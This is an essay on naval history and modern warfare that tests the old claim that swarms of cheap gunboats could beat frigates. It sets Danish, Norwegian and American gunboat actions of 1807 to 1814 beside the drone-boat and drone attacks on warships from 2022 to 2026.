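# Gunboats Against Frigates, Drone Swarms Against Warships: Does the Same Cost Logic Hold?

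## Frigates, gunboats and drones: the terms and the argument

An old argument about naval warfare usually holds that a frigate could sink a gunboat with a single hit, but a whole squadron of gunboats could badly damage the frigate before it sank them all. Gunboats were also cheap and quick to build, so a country with no hope of matching a great navy ship for ship could still put many of them in the water. Since 2022, when Ukraine began sending uncrewed boats full of explosive against the Russian Black Sea Fleet, officers and analysts have made much the same case for drones, arguing that a warship can destroy any one of them but may still lose to a large group.

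### The frigate and the gunboat

A frigate of the Napoleonic period was a fast, square-rigged warship with one main gun deck, about 28 to 50 guns and a crew of several hundred. French builders developed the type around 1740, and the British copied the ones they captured. The deck below the main battery held no guns, so the battery sat high above the water and a frigate could keep fighting in seas that forced bigger ships to shut their lower gunports. It could carry six months' stores. Navies used frigates to scout, escort convoys and raid trade. The argument is probably about frigates rather than the larger ships of the line because frigates often sailed alone, which made them the expensive ships that a gunboat squadron had the best chance of catching without support.

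Nearly all of a frigate's guns pointed sideways. Sailors used "broadside" to mean both the row of cannon along one side and the firing of that whole row together. The British Amazon class of 1773, a fairly small type with 32 guns and 220 men, could fire about 228 pounds of iron in one broadside, counting the short, heavy carronades on its upper works. It could fire only a few guns over the bow or stern. To aim the rest, the captain had to turn the ship, which required wind. In a calm, the ship's boats could haul the bow round, but slowly.

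A gunboat carried one very heavy gun on as small a vessel as possible. The Spanish admiral Antonio Barceló designed his for the siege of Gibraltar, which Spain began in 1779. Observers on Gibraltar estimated that the boats were 70 feet long and 20 feet wide, and noted a 26-pounder in the bow, a single small mast and astonishing speed under oars. One night in June 1780, four of them crossed the bay with three larger oared and sailing craft, and the attackers put three shots through the *Panther*, a British ship of 60 guns. Barceló later added armour. The siege failed, but the Spanish navy kept the boats. The British adopted the idea and launched twelve gunboats of their own at Gibraltar in 1782, each with 21 men and an 18- or 24-pounder.

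Sweden developed its gunboats to fight among the Baltic skerries, the small rocky islands off Sweden and Finland, where its army had its own fleet. The naval architect Fredrik Henrik af Chapman first designed "archipelago frigates" for this fleet, big hybrids with both oars and sails. The heavy ones were too clumsy inshore in the war with Russia of 1788 to 1790. Chapman's small rowed craft did much better, and after the war they made up most of the fleet. The larger type, the gun sloop, was 15 to 20 metres long, with a heavy gun at each end and 50 to 64 men, two to an oar. The gun yawl was shorter, floated in about 75 centimetres of water, and had one heavy gun facing astern and a crew of about 24.

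Denmark-Norway adopted the Swedish designs in 1807, after a British force bombarded Copenhagen and carried off or destroyed most of the Danish fleet. Its yards built more than 200 boats for the war that followed. The larger type carried two 24-pounders and roughly 70 to 80 men, and the smaller type carried a single 24-pounder. The navy also had a few mortar boats. The smallest were little more than ship's boats fitted with a mortar, and they tended to leak badly after firing five to seven shells. For the rougher Norwegian coast, the navy built ten schooners with 30 oars each.

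The sailing journalist Strauch (2024), in *The gunboat dinghy from Korsør*, describes a working replica of the smaller Danish type, 14.56 metres long and 3 metres wide. The original boats carried 24 men, 18 of them at the oars, and the gun pointed over the stern. The crew rowed towards the enemy, turned the boat 180 degrees and fired backwards, using the boat for fine aiming. A well-drilled crew could fire once every three and a half minutes. At that rate, twenty boats together would fire a 24-pound ball about every ten seconds, and with 160 balls on board each boat, they could in principle keep firing for nine hours.

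Gunboats were best suited to calm weather, when the tall ships could barely manoeuvre. They approached at a sharp angle to the bow or stern, clear of the broadside. According to Strauch, they also lay so low that a big ship had trouble pointing its guns down at them once they were close. No boat was supposed to operate alone. If the wind picked up again, they retreated to the shallows, where the frigate could not follow. They could find repairs, food and replacement rowers in almost any harbour town.

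The gunboats could not go far out to sea, because their oars missed the water in high waves. The Danish Maritime Authority keeps the replica in harbour once the wind reaches ten metres a second or the waves reach 75 centimetres, though this is a modern rule for a boat that carries passengers, and wartime crews took far bigger risks.

Ten of these boats roughly equal an Amazon-class frigate in weight of shot and crew. Together they fire 240 pounds of iron and need 240 men, against the frigate's 228 pounds and 220 men. The comparison is crude, because the frigate's lighter guns would have fired faster, while the gunboats' heavier shot hit harder. Some Danish lists also give the small type a wartime crew of 41, which would mean the boats needed even more men. Gunboats do not seem to have saved any manpower, and any savings were in timber, masts and time in the shipyard.

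### Drones, drone boats and autonomous weapons

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it hits its target. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that Russia has also built in large numbers. It does the same job as a cruise missile but is slower, carries a smaller warhead and costs much less. A drone boat is an uncrewed surface vessel, steered remotely or by its own software. Most drone boats that have attacked warships carried an explosive charge and blew up against the hull, though some newer ones fire missiles and can return afterwards.

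Comparing drones to gunboats needs some care, because a gunboat fired shots, while a one-way attack drone is itself the shot. A gunboat squadron could win a fight without losing a boat, but a salvo of one-way drones loses every drone that reaches the target and usually every drone that misses. A count of "attackers lost" therefore means something different in the two cases. It also leaves out crew deaths, which could number two dozen or more when a gunboat sank but don't occur on an uncrewed drone boat.

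The target, the frigate, is different too. Navies dropped the word "frigate" in the nineteenth century and revived it in the Second World War for a mid-sized escort ship, which is roughly what it means now. A modern frigate has engines, so a calm does not leave it helpless. It has radar to detect attackers, and it carries guns and interceptors, which are missiles or drones fired to destroy incoming weapons. People make most of the same arguments about drones and destroyers, which are generally larger than frigates.

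Discussions of drones at sea often use "swarm" for any large number of them. A mass attack is many weapons sent at one target, whether or not they coordinate. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night, with the slow drones leaving first so that the faster missiles could catch up. The planners did that coordinating beforehand, on the ground. In a swarm, the weapons share information and adjust to one another during the attack. Armed examples are harder to find, and the standard illustration is an unarmed one: in a test in 2016, American fighter aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation and made decisions as a group without a leader. Historians write of gunboat "swarm tactics" in a looser sense, meaning little more than a crowd of boats. (The looser sense is not so far off, as it happens. Gunboat officers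 could see one another and change their plans, which is more than most drones in a salvo can do.)

Whether a drone is remotely controlled or autonomous is a separate matter from how many are used. Most of Ukraine's drone boats have been remotely controlled by a distant operator who watches a camera picture and steers over a satellite link. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, works this way. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a hostile radar, then dives on it without anyone approving that particular target. A basic Shahed fits neither description, because a person chooses its target by entering coordinates before launch and no one steers it in flight.

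A weapon can therefore be autonomous without belonging to a swarm, as a lone Harpy is. A swarm could also set its own spacing and routes but leave the choice of target to a person. People who predict that artificial intelligence will make mass attacks decisive sometimes mean that drones will coordinate with each other and sometimes that they will operate without a radio link, and these claims need separate evidence.

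### The argument in five premises

Advocates of gunboats concluded, as advocates of drones do now, that the weaker side should spend its money on many small attackers rather than a few large ships. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. Equal money buys more striking power in many small craft than in one large ship. A low price per boat is not enough to establish this. Crews, bases, transport and replacements cost money too, and the striking power that counts is what arrives at the target. A frigate's price also bought things other than striking power, such as six months at sea.

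2. The large ship can destroy only so many attackers in the time it has. If a ship needs a minute for each boat and the boats need ten minutes to close, ten boats sink and the eleventh gets through. The point at which attackers arrive faster than the defender can engage them is called saturation, and an attacker that gets through the defence is a leaker. Ammunition sets a further limit. Magazine depth is the number of defensive shots a ship carries before it must reload, and a modern ship with a few dozen interceptors could reach the end of them in a way that a sailing frigate, with its hold full of round shot, was unlikely to in one afternoon.

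3. Enough attackers can reach the ship and strike together. They have to find it, they have to have the range and the weather, and they have to arrive close enough in time that the defender cannot deal with them one after another. They also have to avoid a shared failure, a single cause that disables many or all of them at once. For gunboats a rising wind could do it. For remotely controlled drones it might be the loss of a radio link.

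4. The damage is worth more than the attackers lost. How much damage a few leakers do depends on the ship's staying power, the number of hits it can take before it is out of action. Analysts often express the result as a cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends in an engagement divided by what the other spends, and the figure moves a great deal with what one chooses to count. Some of the damage may not be to warships at all. The Danish boats, as Strauch notes, forced British merchant ships to sail in escorted convoys, a cost that Britain paid even on days when nobody fired a gun.

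5. The defender has no answer cheap enough to restore the balance. The answer need not be a better frigate. The British at Gibraltar met gunboats with gunboats. A navy can also stay out of reach, add escorts, attack the harbours the boats come from, or find a cheaper way of shooting them down.

The claim that cheap craft can sometimes cripple a costly ship needs only premises 2 and 3, about time and about arriving together, plus a ship that a few hits will cripple. A government that means to build its navy out of small craft needs all five premises to hold in the same waters and the same season. It also has to decide whether it wants sea denial, which means stopping an enemy from using a stretch of sea, or sea control, which means being able to use it itself. Boats that run for the shallows when the wind rises might achieve sea denial when conditions are good, but a country that has to bring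 its own grain ships across open water needs sea control.

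## What gunboats did to sailing warships, 1807 to 1814

Between 1808 and 1811 Danish and Norwegian gunboats captured at least eight small British warships and came close to capturing a large one. They never took a frigate or a ship of the line, and neither did the American gunboats that fought the British in 1813. The old claim is therefore only partly true. A group of gunboats could badly damage a big ship that was unable to move, but big ships could move most of the time.

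The Danish fights took place mainly in the straits that British merchant ships used to reach the Baltic, and the American ones in Chesapeake Bay and Delaware Bay during the War of 1812. Much of what English readers know about the Danish fights comes from William James, a British naval historian of the 1820s. RootsWeb's *1808* reproduces his pages on that year's small actions. For the American fights, the Naval Historical Center's *The Naval War of 1812* (1992) prints letters from officers on both sides. The future president Theodore Roosevelt also covered them in *On the Ocean* (1882), a chapter of the naval history he published at 23. James accused American historians of lying, and Roosevelt accused James of the same, so their figures need some care.

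The table lists the main actions. A dash means that the wind is unclear.

| Date and place | Gunboat force | Opponent | Wind | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 May 1808, Alvøen, near Bergen | Schooner and 5 gunboats | *Tartar*, frigate | — | British: 2 killed, 12 wounded | *Tartar* escaped |
| 4 June 1808, Great Belt | 4 gunboats | *Tickler*, gun-brig | Calm | British: 15 killed, 22 wounded. Danes: 1 wounded | Danes took *Tickler* |
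| 9 June 1808, Saltholm | 21 gunboats and 7 mortar boats (James: 25 vessels) | *Turbulent*, gun-brig; *Thunder*, bomb vessel; convoy of 70 | Calm from 5 p.m. | British: at least 3 wounded | Danes took *Turbulent* and 10 to 13 merchant ships |
| 19 June 1808, off Kristiansand | Brig and 6 gunboats | *Seagull*, brig-sloop | Breeze, then calm | British: 8 killed, 20 wounded | *Seagull* surrendered and sank |
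| 2 August 1808, Great Belt | 16 gunboats | *Tigress*, gun-brig | — | British: 2 killed, 8 wounded | Danes took *Tigress* |
| 1 October 1808, off Gothenburg | About 20 armed small craft | *Cruiser*, brig-sloop | Breeze (James's guess) | Danes: 1 vessel | *Cruiser* drove them off |
| 20 October 1808, south of Dragør | 25 gun and mortar boats, 7 launches | *Africa*, 64 guns | Calm | British: 9 killed, 51 to 53 wounded. Danes: 1 or 2 boats sunk | *Africa* survived, badly damaged |
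| 10 August 1809, off Fredriksvern | 15 gunboats | *Allart*, brig | — | British: 1 killed, 3 wounded | Danes took *Allart* |
| 2 September 1809, off the Skaw | Gunboat flotilla | *Minx*, gun-brig | — | British: 2 killed, 9 wounded | Danes took *Minx* |
| 23 May 1810, off the Skaw | 7 gunboats | *Raleigh*, brig-sloop; *Alban*; a hired cutter | — | Danes: 1 boat blown up, the rest heavily damaged | British won |
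| 23 July 1810, Silda, Norway | 2 gun schooners and 1 gunboat | 7 boats from the frigates *Belvidera* and *Nemesis* | — | Norwegians: 4 killed. British: disputed | British took both schooners; the gunboat burned |
| 12 September 1810 | 6 gunboats | *Alban* | Calm | British: 2 killed, 3 wounded | Danes took *Alban* |
| 23 April 1811, near Uddevalla | 3 gunboats | *Swan*, hired cutter | — | British: 2 killed | *Swan* surrendered and sank |
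| 20 June 1813, Hampton Roads | 15 gunboats | *Junon*, frigate, then two more ships | Very light, then a breeze | British: 1 killed, 3 wounded. Americans: 1 killed, 2 wounded | Gunboats withdrew |
| 29 July 1813, Delaware Bay | 8 gunboats and 2 block-sloops | *Junon*; *Martin*, sloop, aground | — | British: 7 killed, 13 wounded. Americans: 7 wounded | British took 1 gunboat |

### Small warships caught in a calm

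The usual loser was a gun-brig, a two-masted warship with about 12 guns and 50 men that often escorted convoys. Most of its guns were carronades, which fired a heavy ball a short distance. The gunboats had long 18- and 24-pounders and sometimes 36-pounders. James thought this mismatch left the gun-brigs especially exposed, and it probably did, since a gunboat could hit a brig from a distance at which the brig could barely return fire. At long range, then, the cheap boat was better armed, unlike in the old argument about frigates.

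The *Tickler* was alone in the Great Belt, one of the straits through Denmark, when four gunboats attacked it in a calm. It surrendered after four hours, with 37 of its 50 men dead or wounded.

Five days later the Danes attacked a convoy of seventy merchant ships, which had left the anchorage at Malmö at two in the afternoon with a moderate northerly wind. Three gun-brigs and the bomb vessel *Thunder*, a ship built to carry mortars, escorted the convoy. The wind began to fall at half past four and had gone by five. At twenty past five, off the island of Saltholm, the gunboats reached the gun-brig *Turbulent* at the rear of the convoy. They shot away its main topmast within twenty minutes, then rowed alongside and boarded it. The other two gun-brigs were too far off to join in.

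The gunboats then formed up behind the *Thunder* and off both its quarters, the rear corners of a ship. According to James, the crew pushed two 6-pounders out through the stern ports to fire back. The *Thunder* was still fighting at ten past ten, when the Danes gave up the attack and rowed home with the merchant ships they had captured.

This battle happened in 1808, though some modern summaries list it under 1809. James dates it to 1808, and Lloyd's List, the London shipping newspaper, reported the *Turbulent*'s capture that June. Antiques Trade Gazette's *captain who saved the bacon in danish attack* covers the auction of a letter about the fight by the *Thunder*'s captain, James Caulfield. It dates the action to 9 June 1808 and credits Caulfield with preventing a successful attack on the convoy. But gunboats captured about a dozen of the convoy's ships, more than they took from any other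 convoy in the war, and merchants in the north of England published a protest in Hull.

The best first-hand account of a defeat is by Captain R. B. Cathcart of the *Seagull*, a brig-sloop (a two-masted warship larger than a gun-brig). He wrote it in Kristiansand the day after he lost his ship, and The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed it that September. On 19 June 1808 he saw a brig close to the Norwegian shore and chased it in a fresh breeze. When he came within gunshot at half past four, the brig raised Danish colours and opened fire. At about the same time, the wind nearly died.

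Cathcart's men got out their sweeps, the long oars that moved a small warship in a calm, and tried to row between the brig and the land. The Danes shot most of the oars away. At twenty past five, with the wind now gone, several gunboats came out from behind the rocks. They took position off both of the *Seagull*'s quarters and fired along the length of the ship, while the brig fired from ahead on the left side. Only the *Seagull*'s left-hand guns could hit anything. By half past six, five of them were out of action, and the crew could not turn the ship to use the guns on the right. An hour later, with five feet of water in the hold, Cathcart surrendered. The ship sank so fast that several Danes aboard drowned.

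The details in Cathcart's letter fit with other accounts of these fights, though a captain who has just lost his ship has good reason to dwell on the calm and the odds. The odds were certainly long. He put the Danish force at a 20-gun brig, the *Lougen*, and six gunboats, most with two 24-pounders and each with 50 to 70 men. That is at least 300 men in the gunboats alone. He blamed the gunboats for the slaughter, but the *Lougen* had eighteen 18-pounders and must have done much of it.

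None of these captures used manpower very efficiently. Sixteen gunboats took the *Tigress* after an hour. Even if all of them were of the smallest type, with a crew of 24, they had 384 men against a crew of about 50. Fifteen gunboats chased the *Allart* for three hours and fought it for two before it surrendered. One of the most even fights was in April 1810, when Lieutenant Skibsted's four gunboats took a British gunboat, the *Grinder*.

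### The *Tartar* and the *Africa*

Danish and Norwegian boats also attacked bigger ships. In May 1808 the frigate *Tartar* approached Bergen under Dutch colours, looking for a Dutch frigate that had already left. Its captain instead sent boats into the harbour at night to capture merchant ships, and when they came under heavy fire he took the *Tartar* in to cover them. A schooner and five gunboats attacked the frigate, killing the captain and one other man and wounding twelve before it got away.

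Roosevelt wrote that Danish gunboats twice damaged frigates so badly that they had to return to Britain. He did not name the frigates. One may have been the *Tartar*, and another was probably the *Melpomene*, which about twenty gunboats attacked in the Great Belt in May 1809.

The gunboats came closest to a great success on 20 October 1808, against the *Africa*. It was larger than a frigate, though it was the smallest kind of ship of the line, with 64 guns on two decks and a crew of roughly 500. It had left Karlskrona in Sweden on 15 October with the *Thunder* and some smaller escorts, guarding 137 homebound merchant ships. (The National Archives' catalogue entry for a letter Caulfield wrote that November gives 130 ships, and has the *Africa* coming as far as Dragør, near Copenhagen.) By the morning of the 20th, all but four of the merchant ships had reached the channel at Malmö. The *Africa*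 anchored about eight miles south of Dragør to protect them.

James gives the times, in the account that RootsWeb reproduces:

- At about 12.40 the *Africa*'s crew saw a flotilla coming to attack the convoy. The ship got under way to meet it.
- At 1.00 the last of the wind died.
- At 1.15 the crew cleared the ship for action. The Danes still had a long way to row.
- At 2.55 the gunboats came within range. They placed themselves off the bows and quarters, where few of the *Africa*'s guns could point, and opened fire with round shot and grape, which is a cluster of small balls that spreads out and kills men on deck.
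- At 6.45 it was too dark to go on.

Twice in those four hours a shot brought down the *Africa*'s flag, and the Danes, thinking the ship had surrendered, cheered and rowed forward. Both times the crew raised the flag again and fired on them, and the Danes hurried back to their safer positions.

By evening the masts and lower yards were badly damaged, and much of the rigging and sails hung in pieces. Several large shot had gone through the hull near the waterline. The stern and all the ship's boats were wrecked. Nine men were dead. James's list of the wounded adds up to 53, while another count is 51. Captain Barrett, who was slightly wounded, gave up both his cabins to the other wounded.

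James thought two more hours of daylight and calm would have forced the *Africa* to sink or surrender. The ship returned to Karlskrona for repairs. Because James was a British historian, his admission that rowing boats had nearly beaten one of his own navy's two-deckers deserves more weight than the same claim from a Dane. But he was not there, and some of his numbers look too high. He credits the flotilla with 80 heavy long guns "upon a moderate estimate". The largest Danish gunboats carried two heavy guns each, so even if all 32 craft had been that type, including the launches and mortar boats, they would have had 64. His figure of 1,600 men, or 50 to a boat, is more believable.

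Each side could describe the result differently. The German title of *Das Engl*, an 1808 drawing at Royal Museums Greenwich, describes the Danish gunboats chasing the ship away, which they did. But they had come to attack the convoy and instead spent the whole afternoon fighting its escort.

The *Africa*'s fight also casts some doubt on the other half of the old claim, that a big ship could sink a gunboat with one hit. One hit may have been enough, but hits were rare. In nearly four hours, the British saw one or two of the 32 boats sink. James explained that the boats were small targets and took care to stay where few guns could reach them. A defender's ability to destroy attackers depended less on how many guns it had than on how many it could aim at them, and in a calm the *Africa* could aim very few of its 64.

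No gunboat ever captured a frigate, but this is weaker evidence against gunboats than it sounds, because they seldom caught a large ship alone in a calm with a whole afternoon to attack it. When they did, the ship was stronger than any ordinary frigate and only just survived. A frigate in its place would probably have been lost.

### Why the wind decided it

The four captures for which the wind is known all happened in a calm. The failures are harder to interpret. In October 1808 the brig-sloop *Cruiser* met about 20 armed small craft off Gothenburg, captured one with ten small guns and 32 men, and chased the rest under the shore batteries of Læsø. James attributed the result to a good breeze, but he said this was a supposition. He had only an abstract of the commander's report and seems to have inferred the wind from the result, so it would be circular to count that fight as evidence that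 wind mattered.

The *Alban* is a better comparison because gunboats fought it twice in the same year. In May 1810 seven gunboats attacked it off the Skaw, the northern tip of Denmark, while it was with the brig-sloop *Raleigh* and a hired cutter. One gunboat blew up, and the British badly damaged the others. In September six gunboats found the *Alban* alone and becalmed, and captured it after four hours. It had no other ships with it this time and perhaps less wind, and nobody can say which difference mattered more. The two are connected, since the *Turbulent* also had other ships with it at Saltholm, but they were not much use in a calm.

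A becalmed ship could not turn to aim its broadside, so the *Seagull* fought for two hours with half its guns. A becalmed ship also could not leave, which mattered because the gunboats needed hours of firing to win. Flat water helped the gunboats' aim. A breeze at any point could free the ship and end the fight, and a rising wind also made the gunboats roll.

Even in a calm, gunboats were vulnerable to other boats. At Silda in July 1810, a scouting boat from the frigate *Belvidera* found three Norwegian gun vessels in a deep bay. The next morning the *Belvidera* and the *Nemesis* sent seven rowing boats in after them. The British captured two schooners, each with two long 24-pounders and 45 men. The crew of the third vessel ran it up a fjord and abandoned it, and it burned. The British reported no losses, but in Norwegian accounts one of the gun vessels hit a British boat and killed several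 men. In both versions, the British kept the schooners. Boarding parties like this were among the more effective British answers to gunboats throughout the war.

### Fifteen gunboats against the *Junon*

The United States had built a large force of gunboats under President Jefferson, who, according to Roosevelt, at one stage wanted a navy of nothing else. When a British squadron entered Chesapeake Bay in early 1813, the gunboats at Norfolk, Virginia, were in poor shape. In letters printed by the Naval Historical Center, Captain Charles Stewart of the American frigate *Constellation* told the navy secretary in March that they could not protect themselves if the British tried to board them at night. He sent ten back to the navy yard and divided their crews among the rest, which were still only about half manned. Some of the local militia had deserted for fear of having to serve in the gunboats.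 A few days later he listed only seven boats as fit for use. A party he sent under a flag of truce learned that the British had sent 600 men in boats one night to seize the gunboats, but had found them gone.

By June, Captain John Cassin, the navy yard's commander, had fifteen gunboats ready, with crews from the *Constellation* and fifty soldiers with muskets. On the evening of the 19th the British frigate *Junon* anchored off Newport News. Two other warships, the *Narcissus* and the *Barrosa*, anchored as close to it as wind and tide allowed. Cassin saw that the *Junon* was becalmed and ordered Captain Joseph Tarbell to attack.

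Cassin watched from his own boat, and he and the *Junon*'s captain, James Sanders, each wrote a report within about a day. The gunboats left at eleven on Saturday night, in two divisions, but squalls and contrary winds delayed them. Sanders saw them moving towards him in a light, shifting wind at half past two on Sunday morning, and reported that they opened fire soon afterwards. Cassin put the first shots at four, from about three quarters of a mile. At half past four, in Cassin's account, a breeze sprang up from the east-north-east, and the *Narcissus* and the *Barrosa* got under way. Sanders also got the *Junon* under sail and turned it from time to time to bring its guns to bear. The gunboats, still firing, drew off as the other ships came up. Sanders stopped at half past six because he was getting into shallow water and did not know the river.

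The two men described the battle very differently. Cassin wrote that the *Junon* had been "certainly very severely handled" and that another half hour of calm would have meant its capture or destruction.

Cassin heard the shot strike and later saw the ship heeled over, with boats and working platforms around it. Sanders reported that one marine was killed and three seamen were wounded, that several shot hit the hull, and that some rigging was cut. Another seaman died when one of the *Junon*'s own guns exploded after the gunboats had gone. Sanders thought his squadron would have done very well if it had managed a proper fight.

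Cassin and Sanders may both have been honest about what they saw. Crews heeled a ship over to patch holes near the waterline, and Sanders admitted to shot in the hull. But Cassin's claim about the half hour is hard to believe. The *Junon* had four dead and wounded, while the *Africa* had more than sixty after nearly four hours under fire from twice as many boats and still did not surrender.

The American boats also suffered little. An 18-pound ball killed a master's mate on one gunboat and lodged in the mast. Another shot hit a second boat at the waterline. Neither boat sank, so a single hit did not always destroy a gunboat either.

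Later writers played the fight down or up to suit their preferences. James described it in an earlier book, which Historic Niagara Digital Collections has put online, and mocked Cassin's letter. He reported one or two shots in the *Junon*'s hull and one man killed, which is less than its own captain reported. He also put the attack at four in the afternoon. Cassin had written "4 P.M." by mistake, and James, who printed the letter in an appendix, seems to have copied the error. Roosevelt criticized both sides. He wrote that the gunboats anchored too far away, swung round so that they could not shoot, and then crept closer, while the *Junon* replied with a few hasty volleys and tried to get away. He gave the credit to the *Barrosa*. Both historians named the third British ship as the *Laurestinus*, but Sanders, who was there, named the *Narcissus*.

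The American Battlefield Trust's recent article *The Decision at Craney Island* calls the attack successful, and in one respect it was, because it helped persuade the American commanders at Norfolk to defend Craney Island, which guarded the river to the town. On 19 June they had voted unanimously to abandon the island. When they met again on the 20th, they had news of the gunboat attack, a confident engineer argued for staying, and only two voted to leave. The British landing failed two days later. The engineer's case may have mattered more than the gunboats, but Admiral Warren mentioned the fifteen gunboats beside the island when he explained why he had called off the British attack.

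### The Delaware flotilla

American gunboats seem to have had a better chance on 29 July. The British sloop *Martin* ran aground on the edge of a shoal in Delaware Bay, and the *Junon* anchored near enough to support it. Lieutenant Samuel Angus attacked with eight gunboats, each with 25 men and a long 32-pounder, and two heavier vessels called block-sloops. According to Roosevelt, they fired for an hour from so far away that neither side suffered any damage.

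During that hour one gunboat, No. 121, drifted a mile and a half from the others. The British sent seven boats with 140 men to take it. The gunboat's commander, a sailing master named Shead, anchored and fought. His cannon broke loose from its mounting at the first shot, and the second nearly tore the carriage apart. His crew kept fighting with small arms until the British boarded. His crew had killed seven of the attackers and wounded thirteen, several times the loss that fifteen gunboats had inflicted with their cannon off Norfolk.

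A grounded ship cannot turn or leave, any more than a becalmed one can. If immobility were enough, the *Martin* should have been in serious trouble. The gunboats also had to get close enough to hit it, and these did not. (Their officers blamed the gunpowder.)

### Why the Danes did better

Congress had hoped that American gunboats would do what the Danish ones had done. Roosevelt thought the American boats failed mainly because they were bad boats. In any wind the heavy gun made them lean so far that the crew could not fire and had trouble keeping them upright. Even in smooth water they could not fight at anchor, so the crew had to hold them in position with oars. The recoil then set them rolling, which spoiled the aim of every shot after the first. Roosevelt added that their officers usually attacked from too far away to do harm or suffer any. He did not blame cowardice. Men from the same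 flotillas served as gunners on land at Bladensburg in 1814, and some stayed at their guns until British soldiers bayoneted them.

Some of this was just as true of the Danish boats, but the recoil may be a real difference. The smaller Danish type fired over the stern, so the recoil ran along the length of the hull. Many of the small American boats carried a gun on a pivot, and when it fired to the side, the recoil went across the narrow hull and made the boat roll. Roosevelt does not draw this comparison, but it fits his complaint.

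Range was probably more important. The Danes fired grape at the *Africa*, which was useful only at fairly close range, and they boarded the *Turbulent*. At Norfolk the Americans opened fire from three quarters of a mile, and James says they took care to stay beyond the reach of the *Junon*'s carronades. The Americans also had less practice. The Norfolk flotilla had never taken the offensive before it attacked the *Junon*, and many of its men had come from a frigate just for the attack.

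The comparison is also a little unfair to the Americans. Most Danish successes were against gun-brigs and other small ships, which were often alone. Tarbell's boats attacked a frigate that carried long 18-pounders and had two other warships close by. Norwegian boats did more damage to the frigate they attacked at Alvøen, but it escaped too. The Danes also had calm weather more often, in narrow straits that British convoys could not avoid.

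Roosevelt thought the larger American gunboats, which were about 90 tons and had proper sails, were worth having. On the southern coast and in Long Island Sound, they escorted small trading vessels from port to port, chased off privateers and kept the frigates' boats at a distance. He called the ones in the Sound "invaluable", although they hardly ever fought a warship.

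## What drones and small boats have done to modern warships

Ukrainian drone boats sank at least five Russian warships and patrol ships between February 2024 and November 2026. Over much the same period the Houthi movement in Yemen, and then Iran, repeatedly attacked American and European warships with drones, missiles and small boats, without a confirmed hit. In arguments over cheap craft, supporters usually cite the Black Sea and doubters the Red Sea.

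Modern frigates have fared about as well against drones as sailing frigates did against gunboats. In these campaigns, drones hit at least two Russian frigates, the *Admiral Makarov* in 2022 and the *Admiral Essen* in 2026. Both were in or near harbour, and neither sank.

The table lists the main attacks. "Remote" means a distant operator steered the drones, and "preset" means people entered a route or target before launch. The column on steering leaves out missiles, which guide themselves. A dash means the point is unclear.

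| Date and place | Attackers | Steering | Target | Target's state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2022, Sevastopol | 6 to 8 drone boats, about 9 aerial drones | Remote | *Admiral Makarov*, frigate; *Ivan Golubets*, minesweeper | In or near harbour | Drone boats hit both; little damage |
| 24 May 2023, north of the Bosphorus | 3 drone boats | Remote | *Ivan Khurs*, intelligence ship | Moving | Ship survived; damage disputed |
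| 25 July and 1 August 2023, Black Sea | 2, then 3 drone boats (Russian counts) | Remote | *Sergey Kotov*, patrol ship, the second time with a sister ship | On patrol | Russia: crews destroyed every boat |
| 4 August 2023, off Novorossiysk | At least 1 drone boat | Remote | *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, landing ship | Just outside port | Badly damaged; tugs brought it in |
| 14 September 2023, Black Sea | 5 drone boats (Russian count) | Remote | *Sergey Kotov* | At sea | Ship survived; damage disputed |
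| 1 February 2024, near Lake Donuzlav, Crimea | At least 6 drone boats | Remote | *Ivanovets*, corvette | Moving, apparently alone | Sank |
| 14 February 2024, off Alupka, Crimea | Several drone boats | Remote | *Caesar Kunikov*, landing ship | At sea | Sank |
| 5 March 2024, near the Kerch Strait | Several drone boats | Remote | *Sergey Kotov* | At sea | Sank |
| 28 August 2025, mouth of the Danube | 1 Russian drone boat | — | *Simferopol*, Ukrainian reconnaissance ship | — | Sank |
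| 6 April 2026, Novorossiysk | Drones, number unclear | — | *Admiral Essen*, frigate | Docked | Burned for over 18 hours |
| July 2026 | Drone boat | — | *Izumrud*, patrol ship | — | Sank |
| 22 November 2026, Benghazi, Libya | 7 drone boats | — | *Merkury*, corvette | Docked | Capsized |
| 9 December 2023, Red Sea | 2 aerial drones | Preset | *Languedoc*, French frigate | On patrol | Crew shot down both |
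| 9 January 2024, Red Sea | 18 aerial drones, 2 cruise missiles, 1 ballistic missile | Preset | Shipping lanes guarded by 3 American destroyers and 1 British | In a group, with carrier aircraft | Defenders shot down all 21 |
| 9 March 2024, Red Sea | At least 28 aerial drones | Preset | American and allied warships and merchant ships | Several ships, with aircraft | No warship hit |
| 11 November 2024, Bab el-Mandeb strait | 8 aerial drones, 5 ballistic missiles, 3 cruise missiles | Preset | *Stockdale* and *Spruance*, American destroyers | Moving together | No hits |
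| 4 May 2026, Strait of Hormuz | Small boats, drones and cruise missiles | Crews in the boats | *Truxtun* and *Mason*, American destroyers, and ships under their protection | Moving | No destroyer hit; at least 6 boats sank |
| 7 May 2026, Strait of Hormuz | Small boats, drones and missiles | Crews in the boats | *Truxtun*, *Mason* and *Rafael Peralta* | Moving together | US: no hits. Iran: "significant damage" |
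| 5 September 2026, Gulf region | Ballistic missiles | None | American carrier and destroyer | On patrol | US: both evaded |
| About 7–8 September 2026, Gulf region | Ballistic missiles | None | US: one warship. Iran: two destroyers | On patrol | US: no hits. Iran: significant damage to both |

### Three ships in five weeks

The *Ivanovets* was a corvette, the next type down from a frigate. It displaced about 500 tonnes, entered service in 1989, and carried large anti-ship missiles. Group 13, a unit of Ukrainian military intelligence, attacked it at night with the Magura V5, a drone boat about five and a half metres long.

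The unit published footage from the boats' cameras that shows the corvette moving and its crew firing at the boats. The early hits are at the stern, and the ship slows. A later boat heads for a hole that an earlier one tore in the side. A huge explosion follows, probably of the ship's own missiles, and in the last images only the bow is above water. Ukrainian officers counted about six hits.

The *Caesar Kunikov*, which sank two weeks later, was a landing ship, built to put tanks and troops ashore. It was 112 metres long and displaced about 4,000 tonnes fully loaded, as much as a Russian frigate. For defence it had four 57-millimetre guns in two mounts and some short-range anti-aircraft missiles. The drone boats broke open its left side, and it rolled over.

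The *Sergey Kotov* was much newer, having entered service in 2022. The Russian navy had designed its class for patrols and for chasing pirates, and it carried one 76-millimetre gun and two heavy machine guns. Ukrainian intelligence reported damage to the stern and both sides before it sank.

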